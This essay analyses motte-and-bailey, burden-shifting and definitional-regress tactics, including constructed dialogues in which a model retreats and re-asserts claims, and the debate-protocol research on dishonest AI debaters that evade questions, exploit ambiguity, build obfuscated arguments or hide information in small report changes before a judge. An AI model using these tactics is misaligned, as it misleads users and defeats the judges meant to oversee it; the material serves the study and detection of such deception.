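Equivocation, the use of a word in two senses, differs from a motte-and-bailey argument because it can occur within a single argument. For example, someone might argue that a four-day week makes staff more productive, and that a more productive company has more to sell. "Productive" means output per hour in the first claim and total output in the second. A motte-and-bailey argument needs no ambiguous word, since an arguer can retreat from "most" to "some" and both words are clear. The two tactics overlap in Troll's Truisms, where one ambiguous sentence expresses both the motte and the bailey.

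"No true Scotsman" takes its name from a story about a man who says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he hears of a Scotsman who does, he replies that no *true* Scotsman would. He keeps the bold wording but changes who counts as a Scotsman, so that no example can refute him. This becomes a motte-and-bailey if he later relies on the ordinary meaning of "Scotsman", such as by advising a shop in Glasgow not to stock sugar.

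Hedging weakens a claim from the start. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2025) discusses a flight attendant who was asked under cross-examination whether she had falsified an incident report. She answered that, to her knowledge, a colleague had once corrected one. Her answer suggests a denial, but she can retreat from it if someone proves otherwise. An honest hedge tells the listener how sure the speaker is, and the speaker should keep it when repeating the claim. A speaker who says "may raise output" to a critic and "raises output" once the critic has left has used the hedge as a motte.

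An honest concession is the hardest of these to distinguish from a motte-and-bailey, because the speaker also moves from a bold claim to a modest one. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a formal study of the ethics of retracting assertions, describes a speaker who sincerely asserted something, no longer believes it, and lets the listener go on believing it. A full concession would correct the listener's belief, whereas a speaker who says "I only meant some companies" denies that there is anything to correct. But that reply alone does not prove bad faith. *Alex A's Shortform*, a forum post, points out that people may pretend they never made the stronger claim because their opponent would treat an open admission as a humiliation.

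A speaker who retreats from "most companies" to "some companies" when challenged has narrowed the claim if they keep to "some companies" afterward, however ungraciously they conceded. If they later return to "most companies" without new evidence, they haven't narrowed it, even if they apologized when they retreated.

### When a group holds both versions

The test assumes one speaker, but people often bring the charge against movements, parties and schools of thought. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, another forum post, imagines three groups under one label. Members of group A consistently defend a sensible claim, members of group B consistently defend a crazy one, and members of group C assert the crazy claim and retreat to the sensible one. If someone from A cites years of sensible statements, a critic will dismiss them as just the motte. The critic can point to real examples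 from C, and nothing A's members say about their own views can refute the accusation.

Shackel thinks people who declare adherence to the same doctrine are still open to criticism, because some can advance the bailey while others provide cover by defending the motte. This division of roles is sometimes deliberate. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* mentions the youth wings of Finnish political parties, which often make more radical claims than their parent parties, partly by design. But *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* notes that the pattern can also arise without planning, when several people independently form similar but different opinions.

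Whether or not anyone plans it, an audience can mistake arguments for the sensible claim for support for the crazy one. This doesn't mean that any particular member of a group making these claims has argued badly. One reader of *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* would bring the charge only against a person who shifts between claims within one work, or across works meant to be consistent. Another suggests testing someone who disowns the bold claim in private by asking them to say in front of their own group that it is false.

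### One model, many conversations

A language model may tell one user that four-day weeks raise output in most companies and another that they raise it in some. This is a related problem, since one might expect a single product to answer consistently, but it isn't a motte-and-bailey argument, because neither user sees both answers and nobody has used proof of the modest claim to support the bold one. Judged separately, the first answer is an unsupported claim and the second may be fine.

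Adapting a defence to the critic is not always dishonest. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl, 2026) illustrates this with a murder mystery. Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene. Colonel Mustard claims he saw her leave the library by the west exit, and Mr Green claims he saw her leave by the east exit at the same moment. She has a witness to answer each accusation, but the two witnesses contradict each other. In the paper's formal model of debate, she may use whichever witness answers the accusation she faces, because nobody can consistently make both accusations. Within a single dispute, however, she must stand by everything she has already said.

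A model is suspect if its claims change depending on whether the user is likely to object. A reader of Shackel's 2014 post described cranks who tell the public that vaccines or genetically modified crops are part of a conspiracy, but tell experts only that they have "concerns". To test a model for this, an experimenter could ask the same question in several hundred fresh conversations, with half of the users presenting themselves as specialists. If the mix of strong claims ("most companies") and weak ones ("some companies") is the same in both halves, the model is merely inconsistent. If the strong claims go mainly to the apparent non-specialists, the model is giving its least supported claims to the people they are most likely to mislead.

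A model that openly withdraws a claim in one conversation may assert it again in the next, because it usually has no record of the withdrawal. Repeating the claim would make a person look insincere, but in a model it shows only that the correction did not last. To fix that, the developer would have to change the model or give it a memory.

### What a detector would need

The table follows a constructed conversation in which the manager knows about the trial of 60 companies.

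| Turn | What happens | Model's commitments afterwards | What a detector can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model claims that four-day weeks raise output in most companies | Most, and therefore some | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The manager objects that output fell at 40 of the 60 companies in a trial | Unchanged | The objection is to "most" |
| 3 | The model replies that it only meant some companies, and cites the 20 where output rose | Some; it has disowned "most" | The model has retreated, perhaps honestly |
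| 4 | The manager agrees that some companies gain, and asks for a paragraph for her board | Unchanged | The challenge has passed |
| 5 | The model writes that output rises in most companies, so hers can expect a gain | Most, with no new support | This is a motte-and-bailey argument |

A detector needs the whole dialogue, because turn 3 alone looks like an honest concession and turn 5 alone is just an overstatement. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) prompts models to judge one passage at a time, which is not enough to detect this tactic. The detector also needs a record of what the model has asserted, disowned and supported. If the model had cited a new survey between turns 3 and 5 in which 1,400 of 2,000 companies gained, returning to "most" would have been reasonable.

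Finally, it has to test which claim implies the other. A test for similarity could treat "most companies gain" and "some companies gain" as the same claim and miss both the retreat and the return. A test for contradiction between the two claims would find none, because both can be true. The conflict is between disowning "most" in turn 3 and asserting it in turn 5.

Testing for implication is harder when the opening claim has no "most" or "some". "Four-day weeks raise output" could mean in all companies, in most, or on average. The speaker can later choose whichever meaning is convenient, so a detector has to infer which one an ordinary reader would have understood. A person in the conversation can ask the speaker which meaning is intended.

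### Existing systems

As of December 2026, no published system appears to have been evaluated on motte-and-bailey arguments. Filament's product page *Motte and Bailey* advertises detecting them "in any text", but if a text ends before the arguer returns to the bold claim, it doesn't contain enough to tell whether one occurred.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes PERSUASIO, a debating platform with some of the parts needed to detect motte-and-bailey arguments. It keeps a list of each speaker's commitments. A language model labels every sentence as one of six moves, including claiming, conceding and retracting, and other prompts update the list. Before adding a claim, the system asks a model whether the claim is already on the list or "semantically similar" to something there. This check doesn't test which claim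 is stronger, so a claim about "some companies" could be treated as a repeat of one about "most companies" and left off the list. The labels are also unreliable. On a test of 60 sentences, three models had average F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. Much of the error came from confusing requests for reasons with other questions.

In PERSUASIO, a debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting its own. In debates between models, each model judges whether it has done either. A model could therefore avoid losing by replacing its bold claim with a modest one without admitting a retraction.

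*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu et al., 2026) describes the closest system to a detector. The system records who has committed to each claim, what the claim rests on, and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. Before the model's next statement is sent, the system traces the claims it rests on and flags the statement if any of them is no longer in good standing. In the manager's conversation, the system would flag turn 5 if it had marked "most companies" as abandoned at turn 3 and linked the board paragraph to that record. But the system treats a renewed assertion as a new argument with its own support, so a repetition with no listed support could pass because it would not rest on anything abandoned.

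The system depends on a language model to interpret each turn correctly. In tests by He and colleagues, the best model reached an F1 of 0.91 on a scripted debugging conversation, and 0.83 on the turns where a claim's standing or the participants' awareness changed. Those turns matter most for catching a retreat, but the conversation had only 13 turns, and only four were of this kind. The participants were also engineers trying to find a fault together, so they had no reason to disguise a change of position.

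Adversarial speech may be harder for models to judge. Zheng and colleagues had people and language models rate witnesses' answers in three well-known American trials by how much each answer helped or harmed the witness's side. Larger models agreed more closely with the human ratings. Models with extra training in reasoning often did worse, and had particular difficulty with witnesses who contradicted themselves.

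## Burden shifting and endless demands for definitions

A speaker who retreats to a motte still has to defend something, but burden shifting and definitional regress let the speaker avoid defending anything and leave the work to the other person. In burden shifting, someone makes a claim and tells the listener to disprove it. In a definitional regress, someone avoids discussing a claim by repeatedly asking what its words mean. Both are easy to mistake for good habits, since careful people also ask for evidence and definitions.

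### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the obligation to support a claim, and whoever has it loses the point if they fail to do so. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, adds that it sets how strong an argument one side needs. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases the evidence need only favour the person making the claim.

The burden of proof initially falls on whoever makes a claim. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, distinguish a dispute, in which two people hold opposite claims and each must prove their own, from a dissent, in which one person makes a claim and the other only doubts it. The manager's exchange with the model about four-day weeks was a dissent. She asked what the model's claim was based on but made no claim about output, so she had nothing to prove.

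Walton and Macagno develop an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A property owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and a rival wants to prevent it. If nobody says anything, the investor keeps his money and the rival gets his way, so the owner has to make the case. The owner cites a town planner who expects prices to rise. The rival points out that the planner is the owner's brother-in-law. The owner replies that many other experts agree. Each remark gives the other man something to answer, which Walton and Macagno call a local burden. Throughout the exchange, the owner still has to convince the investor, which they call the global burden.

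A local burden shifts properly when a speaker has offered a reason good enough to need an answer. Walton gives the example of Alice, who smokes while declaring that nobody should smoke because it is unhealthy. Pointing out the inconsistency obliges her to explain it, though it doesn't show that smoking is healthy. Walton contrasts her with a hunter who answers a charge of cruelty by asking why his critic eats meat. Nobody has yet shown that hunting and eating meat are alike in the relevant way, so before defending his meat-eating, the critic can reasonably ask the hunter to show that they are.

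Someone who replies to "Why A?" with "Why not A?" shifts the burden of proof without giving any reason for A. In an example from *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), a speaker says that journalists get more subjective every day. When a listener asks why he thinks so, he tells her to explain how journalists are as objective as they used to be. If she tries and fails, his claim will look stronger although nobody has supported it.

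Burden shifting works for false claims because people seldom have a rebuttal ready. Suppose listeners can produce a convincing objection on the spot to 10% of false claims and 5% of true ones. A judge who treats the lack of an objection as a concession will then accept 90% of the false claims and 95% of the true ones, so this test does almost nothing to help the judge tell them apart.

It is sometimes fair to answer a question with a question. Walton describes a member of parliament who asks why his constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The government's spokesman answers that the government is doing its best to retrain employees, which leaves the description unchallenged. The spokesman could fairly have asked what made the cutbacks savage, because the question contained a claim that the questioner had not supported.

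People accused of something are another exception, because an innocent person can rarely prove he didn't do it. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* reports an experiment in which 70 Dutch school students read short dialogues where two people made opposite claims and one refused to defend his own. The students generally found the refusal unreasonable, though they were more lenient when his claim supported a common opinion or an existing arrangement. When he was denying an accusation, such as cheating on his partner, they rated the refusal about as reasonable as ordinary sound replies.

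### Whether every challenge needs an answer

Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker must defend an assertion when someone challenges it without giving a reason. Rescorla (2009), in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, defends a broadly egalitarian view, on which every assertion needs a defence once someone challenges it. His opponents, the dialectical foundationalists, hold that some assertions stand until the challenger gives a reason for doubt. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, lists the usual candidates, including reports of what one sees or feels, things everybody knows, and simple truths of arithmetic. On the foundationalist view, someone who says that the sky is blue by day need not defend the claim if the other person merely replies "Is it?"

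The egalitarian view seems to let a questioner demand reasons endlessly by answering each one with another "why?" Rescorla argues in *Epistemic and dialectical regress* that this regress is not worrying. Rhode, who also takes the egalitarian side, points out that failing to convince such a questioner doesn't oblige the speaker to stop believing the claim. A judge would therefore be wrong to treat the speaker's eventual silence as evidence that the claim is false.

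Some of these exchanges can also end without another assertion. In *Assertions Only?*, Bronner (2013) imagines a man who says his pocket watch is broken and, when challenged, takes out the visibly broken watch. His questioner can't ask for proof that the watch is true, because watches are neither true nor false. But she can still ask why the watch is relevant, and Bronner concedes that showing her more objects won't end these questions.

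Walton allows the burden of proof to be more uneven than Rescorla does. In Walton's account, people need no evidence for claims that everyone in the discussion already accepts, and the side with the less plausible claim can start with a heavier burden. He also values the burden of proof because it lets arguments end. Once the participants know what each side must show, they can check after a limited number of moves whether each side has shown it.

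Hahn and Oaksford attribute the weakness of "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" to its content, because our tests would probably miss a ghost and ghosts were unlikely to begin with. They doubt that the weakness is explained by the speaker shifting his burden of proof to the listener. Another argument with the same form and the same place in the conversation can be convincing, as in their drug example.

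According to Walton and Macagno, Hahn and Oaksford also object to a "hasty transference" of the burden of proof from law to ordinary conversation. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a rule for when the evidence is inconclusive, but two people in conversation can become a little more or less confident without settling the question. Walton and Macagno reply that we can't tell whether a remark is relevant, or whether someone has argued from ignorance, without knowing what each person set out to prove.

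Walton discusses a court case that shows how the two approaches differ. A customer said she had left a dress at a dry cleaner's, but she had lost the receipt. The cleaner's books had no record of the dress, and the judge ruled for the cleaner. In Walton's view, the customer had to prove her claim, so she could not argue that it was true because the cleaner couldn't disprove it. Under Hahn and Oaksford's method, the strength of the cleaner's evidence depends on how complete the books were. If the staff recorded 98 out of every 100 dresses, a missing entry is strong evidence that she never left one, but if they recorded only 60, it is much weaker evidence. The judge needs both approaches, because the quality of the books affects how likely it is that she left the dress, and the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

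A speaker who says "prove me wrong" therefore adds no evidence and tries to change which side loses if neither has any.

Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "burden". *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) distinguishes being required to have evidence from being required to provide it. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct should have grounds for thinking so but normally doesn't have to give them, while someone who denies it can expect to be asked why. On this account, the burden of providing evidence is often uneven because that saves time, but the burden of having evidence should be even when the only aim is to find the truth. A model that calls a medicine safe may not need to list the trials unless asked, but it is at fault if it has no grounds for the claim.

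No simple rule seems to settle who bears the burden of proof in every case. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, argues that rules based on a claim's form, on how strongly people believe it, or on its consequences all fail under close inspection. A common rule based on form puts the burden on whoever makes the positive claim, but "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge has no dangerous defects" are much the same claim, stated first positively and then negatively.

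### When both sides have made a claim

Suppose the model writes that four-day weeks raise output and the manager replies that they lower it. Each now has a claim to defend, and each can tell the other to go first. *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) treats this as a problem about order. Both speakers must defend their claims if asked, but only one has what the paper calls the burden of initiative, the duty to do so now.

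They compare two conversations. In one, a man finds his vase broken and tells someone, "You dropped it!" When the other person denies it, the man replies, "Make me believe you didn't." In the other, a woman mentions that a friend's train leaves at ten. Her listener asks, "Is that so?", she answers, "Yes, isn't it?", and he says he thought it left at a different time. Both opening speakers leave the other person to give reasons, but only the owner of the vase seems unfair.

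Van Eemeren and Houtlosser explain the difference by what the speakers already took for granted. An ordinary piece of information fits what both of them accept, so the person who disputes it should say why. An accusation upsets their relationship, so the accuser should give reasons first. So should someone who makes a proposal, because he is asking the listener to change what she expected to happen. By this rule, a model that advises the manager to adopt a four-day week should give its evidence before asking for hers. After that, she has to support her claim that output falls and can't just keep asking for more studies.

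The rule depends on the speakers agreeing about what they take for granted. *Burden Of Proof* (1998), a conference paper, notes that every debater has an interest in shifting the burden to the opponent, and that the accepted view is often unclear. Saying that 2 + 2 = 5 plainly goes against accepted opinion, but it is harder to say what the accepted answer is to "Is woman equal to man?" A rule that favours accepted opinion can also protect a prejudice, and each side may sincerely believe that its own opinion is the accepted one. Once the first speaker has given a reasonable case, a second speaker who makes an opposite claim and still refuses to support it is dodging.

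### When one mistake costs more than the other

Walton describes a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He has no evidence that it is, but he should treat it as loaded until he has checked. Likewise, a doctor in an emergency presumes that the patient's life is in danger if the situation is unclear and the downsides of acting are acceptable. Aijaz and colleagues argue more generally that riskier actions require more evidence.

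A simple calculation shows how much more. Let p be the probability of danger, H the loss from ignoring a real danger, and C the loss from a needless precaution. Taking the precaution has the lower expected loss when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If being shot is 10,000 times as bad as checking an unloaded gun, someone holding a gun should check it whenever the chance that it is loaded exceeds about 0.01%. It is fair to ask someone who wants to wave a gun about to prove that it isn't loaded.

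The risk of an accident justifies treating an unchecked gun as loaded, but not believing that it is. Similarly, a critic of a food supplement can fairly insist that the manufacturer show it to be safe before selling it, and can say that nobody should sell it yet if the manufacturer has no data. But if she goes on to say that the supplement is harmful because nobody has proved it safe, she is making a different claim without accepting the burden of proving it.

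It can also be hard to tell which side's position carries the higher stakes. An opponent of the four-day week might say that lost orders could bankrupt the company, so supporters must prove that output won't fall. A supporter might answer that exhausted staff could cause a fatal accident, so the opponent must prove that a five-day week is safe. Each has made a claim about harm that needs its own evidence. A model that mentions a catastrophe only to avoid giving evidence has shifted the burden with another unsupported claim.

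### Definitional regress

"Definitional regress" is a descriptive label here for a series of demands for definitions that no answer would end and that keeps people from examining the disputed claim. For example, someone who says a company's output fell may have to define "output", then "sale", then "customer", and run out of time before anyone looks at the figures. The term does not seem to be an established name for a tactic in argumentation theory.

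A questioner can respond to any claim by asking for one definition after another. A language has a finite number of words, so a series of definitions must either stop at an undefined word or return to one it has already used. Modern geometry leaves "point" and "line" undefined and still proves theorems about them. Being able to ask for another definition is therefore no evidence against a claim, and the tactic obstructs true claims as easily as false ones.

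These demands get much of their force from an assumption that the philosopher Peter Geach criticised in a 1966 commentary on Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks what piety is. The assumption, which philosophers now call the Socratic fallacy, is that people can't know they are using a term correctly unless they can define it, and that giving examples is no use. Scholars dispute whether Socrates believed this. But Geach's objection is strong, because people know many things without being able to define the words they use to say them. Most of us can tell a chair from a table but would struggle to write a definition that covers every chair. A warehouse manager can know that shipments fell without being able to define "shipment" precisely.

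Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) is the best-known story about a regress of this general kind, though it is about justification. The Tortoise accepts two premises about the sides of a triangle but not the conclusion that follows from them. He asks Achilles to add a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. Achilles writes it down and the Tortoise accepts it, but then asks for another premise to connect all three with the conclusion. The list never ends, because the Tortoise treats every step of reasoning as another premise to add. He is asking something like Bronner's "Why think that's relevant?"

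At some point, people have to apply a word without defining it further, just as Achilles and the Tortoise have to draw a conclusion without adding another premise. Pointing can help in both cases. If someone asks what the manager means by "output", she can show him the column for units shipped in the accounts.

Two other tactics involve supplying definitions instead of demanding them. A persuasive definition, which Charles Stevenson described in 1938, gives a word a new meaning while keeping its emotional force. For example, someone might say that true culture is imaginative sensitivity so that listeners will transfer their admiration for cultured people to imaginative ones. "Humpty Dumptying" is Shackel's name for redefining a word arbitrarily, after the character in Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument". Shackel accused Foucault of doing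 this with "truth". A speaker can combine these tactics with a regress by rejecting every definition the listener offers until the listener accepts one that makes the disputed claim true.

### When asking for a definition is fair

Some disputes really are about words, and asking for a definition ends them. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disputing Definitions*, Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound because it sends vibrations through the air. Barry says it doesn't because nobody has the experience of hearing it. They insult each other and cite dictionaries, although they agree about everything that happens in the forest. Yudkowsky suggests they stop using the word "sound" and say "acoustic vibrations" or "auditory experiences" instead, or invent two new words. They can then agree that the tree produces the vibrations but not the experiences, which resolves the dispute.

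Yudkowsky is also wary of using definitions to win arguments. In *Arguing "By Definition"*, he objects to calling atheism "by definition" a religion to suggest that it shares other features of religions. One reader commented that this was a reason to challenge bad definitions, not to do without definitions, since an argument whose key term has no fixed meaning is like a formula with an unbound variable. The reader has a point, but it applies only to key terms, and not every word in an argument is one.

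A demand for a definition is fair if it meets two conditions:

- two live readings of the term would change the verdict on the disputed claim;
- some answer would satisfy the person asking.

A reading is live if people in that conversation could reasonably intend it. Suppose a company cuts working hours by 20% and output per hour rises by 15%. Total output falls by 8%, since 0.80 × 1.15 = 0.92. The claim that a four-day week raised output is then true of output per hour but false of total output, so it is fair to ask which one the speaker means. It is not fair to ask what "week" means if every live reading of the word gives the same result.

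The test sometimes gives the wrong answer. A newcomer who has never heard of "output per hour" may ask what it means without having two readings in mind, and the definition might not change the verdict. Her question is still reasonable, because she is asking for help and isn't refusing to consider the claim until she gets it. The test should therefore apply only when someone uses a demand for a definition to put off considering a claim.

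Philosophical inquiry is a harder case for the test. Two people trying to work out what justice is may sincerely reject one definition after another for years, and their demands would fail the second condition because they don't know in advance which definition would satisfy them. But the meaning of the word is what they are disputing, so the demands aren't keeping anyone from examining it. The test applies again if someone arguing about a particular prison sentence insists on settling the nature of justice first. The other person can offer an example of a clearly unjust sentence and ask whether this one is like it.

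A patient obstructor can also pass the test by asking one question at a time. If a claim has ten ambiguous words, the obstructor can ask about one, accept the answer politely, and go on to the next. Each question might be fair by itself, but the conversation never reaches the evidence. To prevent this, the asker should name the ambiguities that matter together and say what follows from each reading. "If you mean total output, I disagree, because it fell by 8%" moves the discussion forward whichever reading the speaker chooses. An asker who can't give a verdict on any reading hasn't shown that the definition matters.

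Honest mistakes are still possible with this repair, since a new ambiguity may appear only after an answer. The repair also can't show whether someone who says an answer would satisfy them is telling the truth, which can be judged only by what they do after receiving it.

### Both tactics in one conversation

In the constructed conversation below, the manager has figures from the same company, where hours fell by 20% and output per hour rose by 15%.

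| Turn | What happens | What each side owes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model advises a four-day week because it raises output | The model must support its claim if asked | Nothing wrong yet |
| 2 | The manager asks for evidence | The model owes evidence | Fair request |
| 3 | The model says nobody has shown that output falls, and asks her to show it | The model still owes evidence | Burden shifting |
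| 4 | The manager cites the company where total output fell by 8% | The model also owes an answer to this case | She has moved a local burden properly |
| 5 | The model asks whether its advice should be judged by total output or output per hour | The manager owes a choice of measure | Fair, because the measure changes the verdict |
| 6 | She chooses total output, and shows the column for units shipped | The model owes an answer to the figures | She has met the request |
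| 7 | The model asks what "shipped" means, then what a "unit" is | The model still owes an answer | Unfair, if output fell on every live reading |
| 8 | She asks which definitions would let it accept the figures. It replies that such terms are always contested, so its advice stands | The model owes evidence and an answer | Definitional regress, followed by a claim to have won |

To catch the burden shifting at turn 3, a detector would have to identify the model as the source of the original claim and check that it had given no evidence for it. Flagging every reply that asks for evidence would also catch fair requests. If the manager had asserted at turn 2 that four-day weeks always bankrupt companies, the same request would have been fair, although the model would still have had to defend its own claim. The detector also has to find claims inside questions, as with the "savage" cutbacks.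 PERSUASIO's list of commitments would be a poor basis for this, because the labels behind it are unreliable.

The list would need a second kind of entry for open obligations, which should record who owes what, which claim it concerns, and whether a later turn met it. A local obligation can be met while the global one stays open. If the model had explained the 8% fall at turn 5, perhaps by showing that a flood had closed the factory for a month, it would have answered the manager's example but still had no evidence that four-day weeks raise output. The detector would also have to recognise when an accusation or a serious risk changes who should make their case first, or how much evidence an action needs.

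To catch an endless series of demands for definitions, a detector has to record each term's reasonable meanings and whether the disputed claim is true under each. A detector that only counted requests for definitions would treat turns 5 and 7 alike. To tell them apart, it would have to calculate at turn 5 that output per hour rose while total output fell, and check at turn 7 whether any reasonable meaning of "shipped" or "unit" turns the fall into a rise. If the company had started selling its goods in packs of twelve halfway through the trial, the question about units would be a good one, and the detector would need the shipping records to find that out.

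## Evasion, misleading framing and arguments too long to check

The manager in the earlier conversations could challenge the model because she had a company's figures. Someone who knows far less about a subject than the person arguing may not notice an evasive answer, let alone a false one. One proposed remedy is to have an expert argue the other side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a protocol called debate in 2018. Two AI models argue for different answers before a judge, and each model's training reward depends on whether the judge sides with it. Debate helps only if honest argument has an advantage. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI looked for such an advantage in debates where people played the models' roles.

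### People playing honest and dishonest debaters

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from late 2019 in which one debater argued honestly for the correct answer to a question, another argued for a clearly worse answer, and a judge without their expertise had to pick. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that test conceptual understanding more than calculation. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. It stays the same because the floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the ice melts into that same amount of water.

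The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. It set the target this high so that honesty would have an obvious advantage, not one that only statistics could detect. The early debates, in which people took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, fell well short. The team first blamed inattentive online workers, but smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not decide reliably either.

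The researchers were trying to break their own rules and did most of the debating themselves, so their findings show which dishonest tactics can work, not how often people or models would use them.

### Evasion, framing and looping

In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater understood the question but replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?", then asked about something else. In a transcript this looks like a fair request for a definition. Judges struggled to track which questions had gone unanswered, and the debaters often repeated their most persuasive points.

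The remedy was a fixed structure in which each debater makes two to four claims, 250 characters in all, and attaches objections to the other's claims. A debater can concede or contest an objection. Each later round addresses one contested objection from the round before, until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge assumes that one debater is entirely honest, so the judge's task is to catch a lie rather than weigh two long cases against each other.

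A dishonest debater could also win by controlling the framing. If they persuade the judge to think about the ice cube in terms of the volume of ice, air and water, the honest debater has to spend the debate attacking that framing and may never explain that weight is what matters. The team responded by having both debaters move at the same time, so that each presents their own case and attacks the other's.

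True claims can carry a false implication. Suppose two debaters are arguing about how the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The dishonest debater says that water takes up less room than the ice it came from, that the air in the bubble escapes, and that the level therefore falls. Both premises are true, so a rule that requires the honest debater to contest one of them doesn't help. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a fix in which every round includes an extra question about which answer to the original question is better, given the answers so far. The honest debater can choose to argue about that question and point out that part of the cube was above the water.

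The structure gave dishonest debaters a new way to stall. If chance decides which debater picks the next point of dispute, a dishonest one can pick the same question every time, so the debate repeats without reaching anything the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. If neither is willing to, the debate ends.

They also found that simple win-or-lose scoring rewards false confidence. If something is 98% likely and the dishonest debater calls it 99.99% likely, the bolder forecast looks better 98 times out of 100. They replaced this scoring with a rule that penalizes the bolder forecast so heavily the other two times that the honest figure scores higher on average.

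### Cross-examination

With only 250 characters, debaters can't define every term, so a dishonest debater can leave a term ambiguous and choose its meaning later. In a debate about a floating iceberg with air inside, the dishonest argument was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow, because the air was already displacing water. If it means the ice and the air together, more displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement does not increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the objection, as in a motte-and-bailey argument. Honest debaters could explain the trick, but judges did not reliably follow the explanation.

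Cross-examination is the rule that Barnes and colleagues devised against this. It works as follows:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant, in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument has come under attack since, and it can't communicate with the debater or with other copies.
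4. The opponent can put the question to perhaps ten copies, and quote any of the answers to the judge.

If a debater has settled on a meaning in advance, its copies will give consistent answers, and the opponent can then attack whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. Otherwise, the opponent will catch the debater contradicting itself.

| What the copies say "the iceberg" means | What the honest debater does |
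|---|---|
| Only the ice | Attacks the step from "displacement increases" to "the tub overflows" |
| The ice and the air | Attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air does not sink but escapes |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Shows the judge two conflicting answers |
| Neither, or no clear answer | Rephrases the question, then quotes the evasion |

The last row is the weakest. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't later rely on it, but they expected that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat this rule. A reader pointed out the opposite risk, that two honest copies of the debater might disagree if the question is obscure enough.

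Human debaters can't be copied as a model can, so they needed substitutes for copying. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could return to the original statement and replay the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered the question.

Cross-examination holds debaters to their earlier statements but doesn't stop them from selecting those statements unfairly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a formal protocol in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a computation and an opponent can dispute any report. The judge overturns a report only if it is wrong by more than a set margin. A debater can therefore alter every report slightly, still win almost as often, and use the changes to convey information about an unrelated question. Each change conveys very little, but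 the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result measures how much the judge could learn from these changes, not whether they mislead anyone. A more everyday example would be a model that argues correctly that four-day weeks raise output but takes all its examples from customers of one software firm. Holland and colleagues suggest checking whether small errors are consistently in the same direction.

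### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All these rules depend on the honest debater knowing where the other argument goes wrong. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides. She was fairly sure that without friction the water would squirt equally far from each, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe would squirt farther. She was confident this was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't say which step was at fault.

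Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument with a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is false. In their simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, has any smaller factors. Quick tests can show whether a number has smaller factors without finding them.

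The honest debater says yes, based on a test, and supports the test with a two-step proof. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which nobody had done when Barnes and Christiano wrote. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits that range in two and makes the same claims about each half. Almost every range the debate could end on contains no factor, so the claim the judge finally checks will almost certainly be true.

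The honest debater can only say, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which," and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the test. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, an opponent who insists it contains a mistake somewhere, and a spot check that finds nothing wrong.

Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to tell these two apart, because checking a proof of the test is plainly easier than factoring a huge number. They found no such sign in the physics debates, where they believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. Honest arguments there were also long, and one had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. An expert may reach an answer quickly through concepts and experience that the judge lacks, but need a long, fragile argument to justify it to a layperson.

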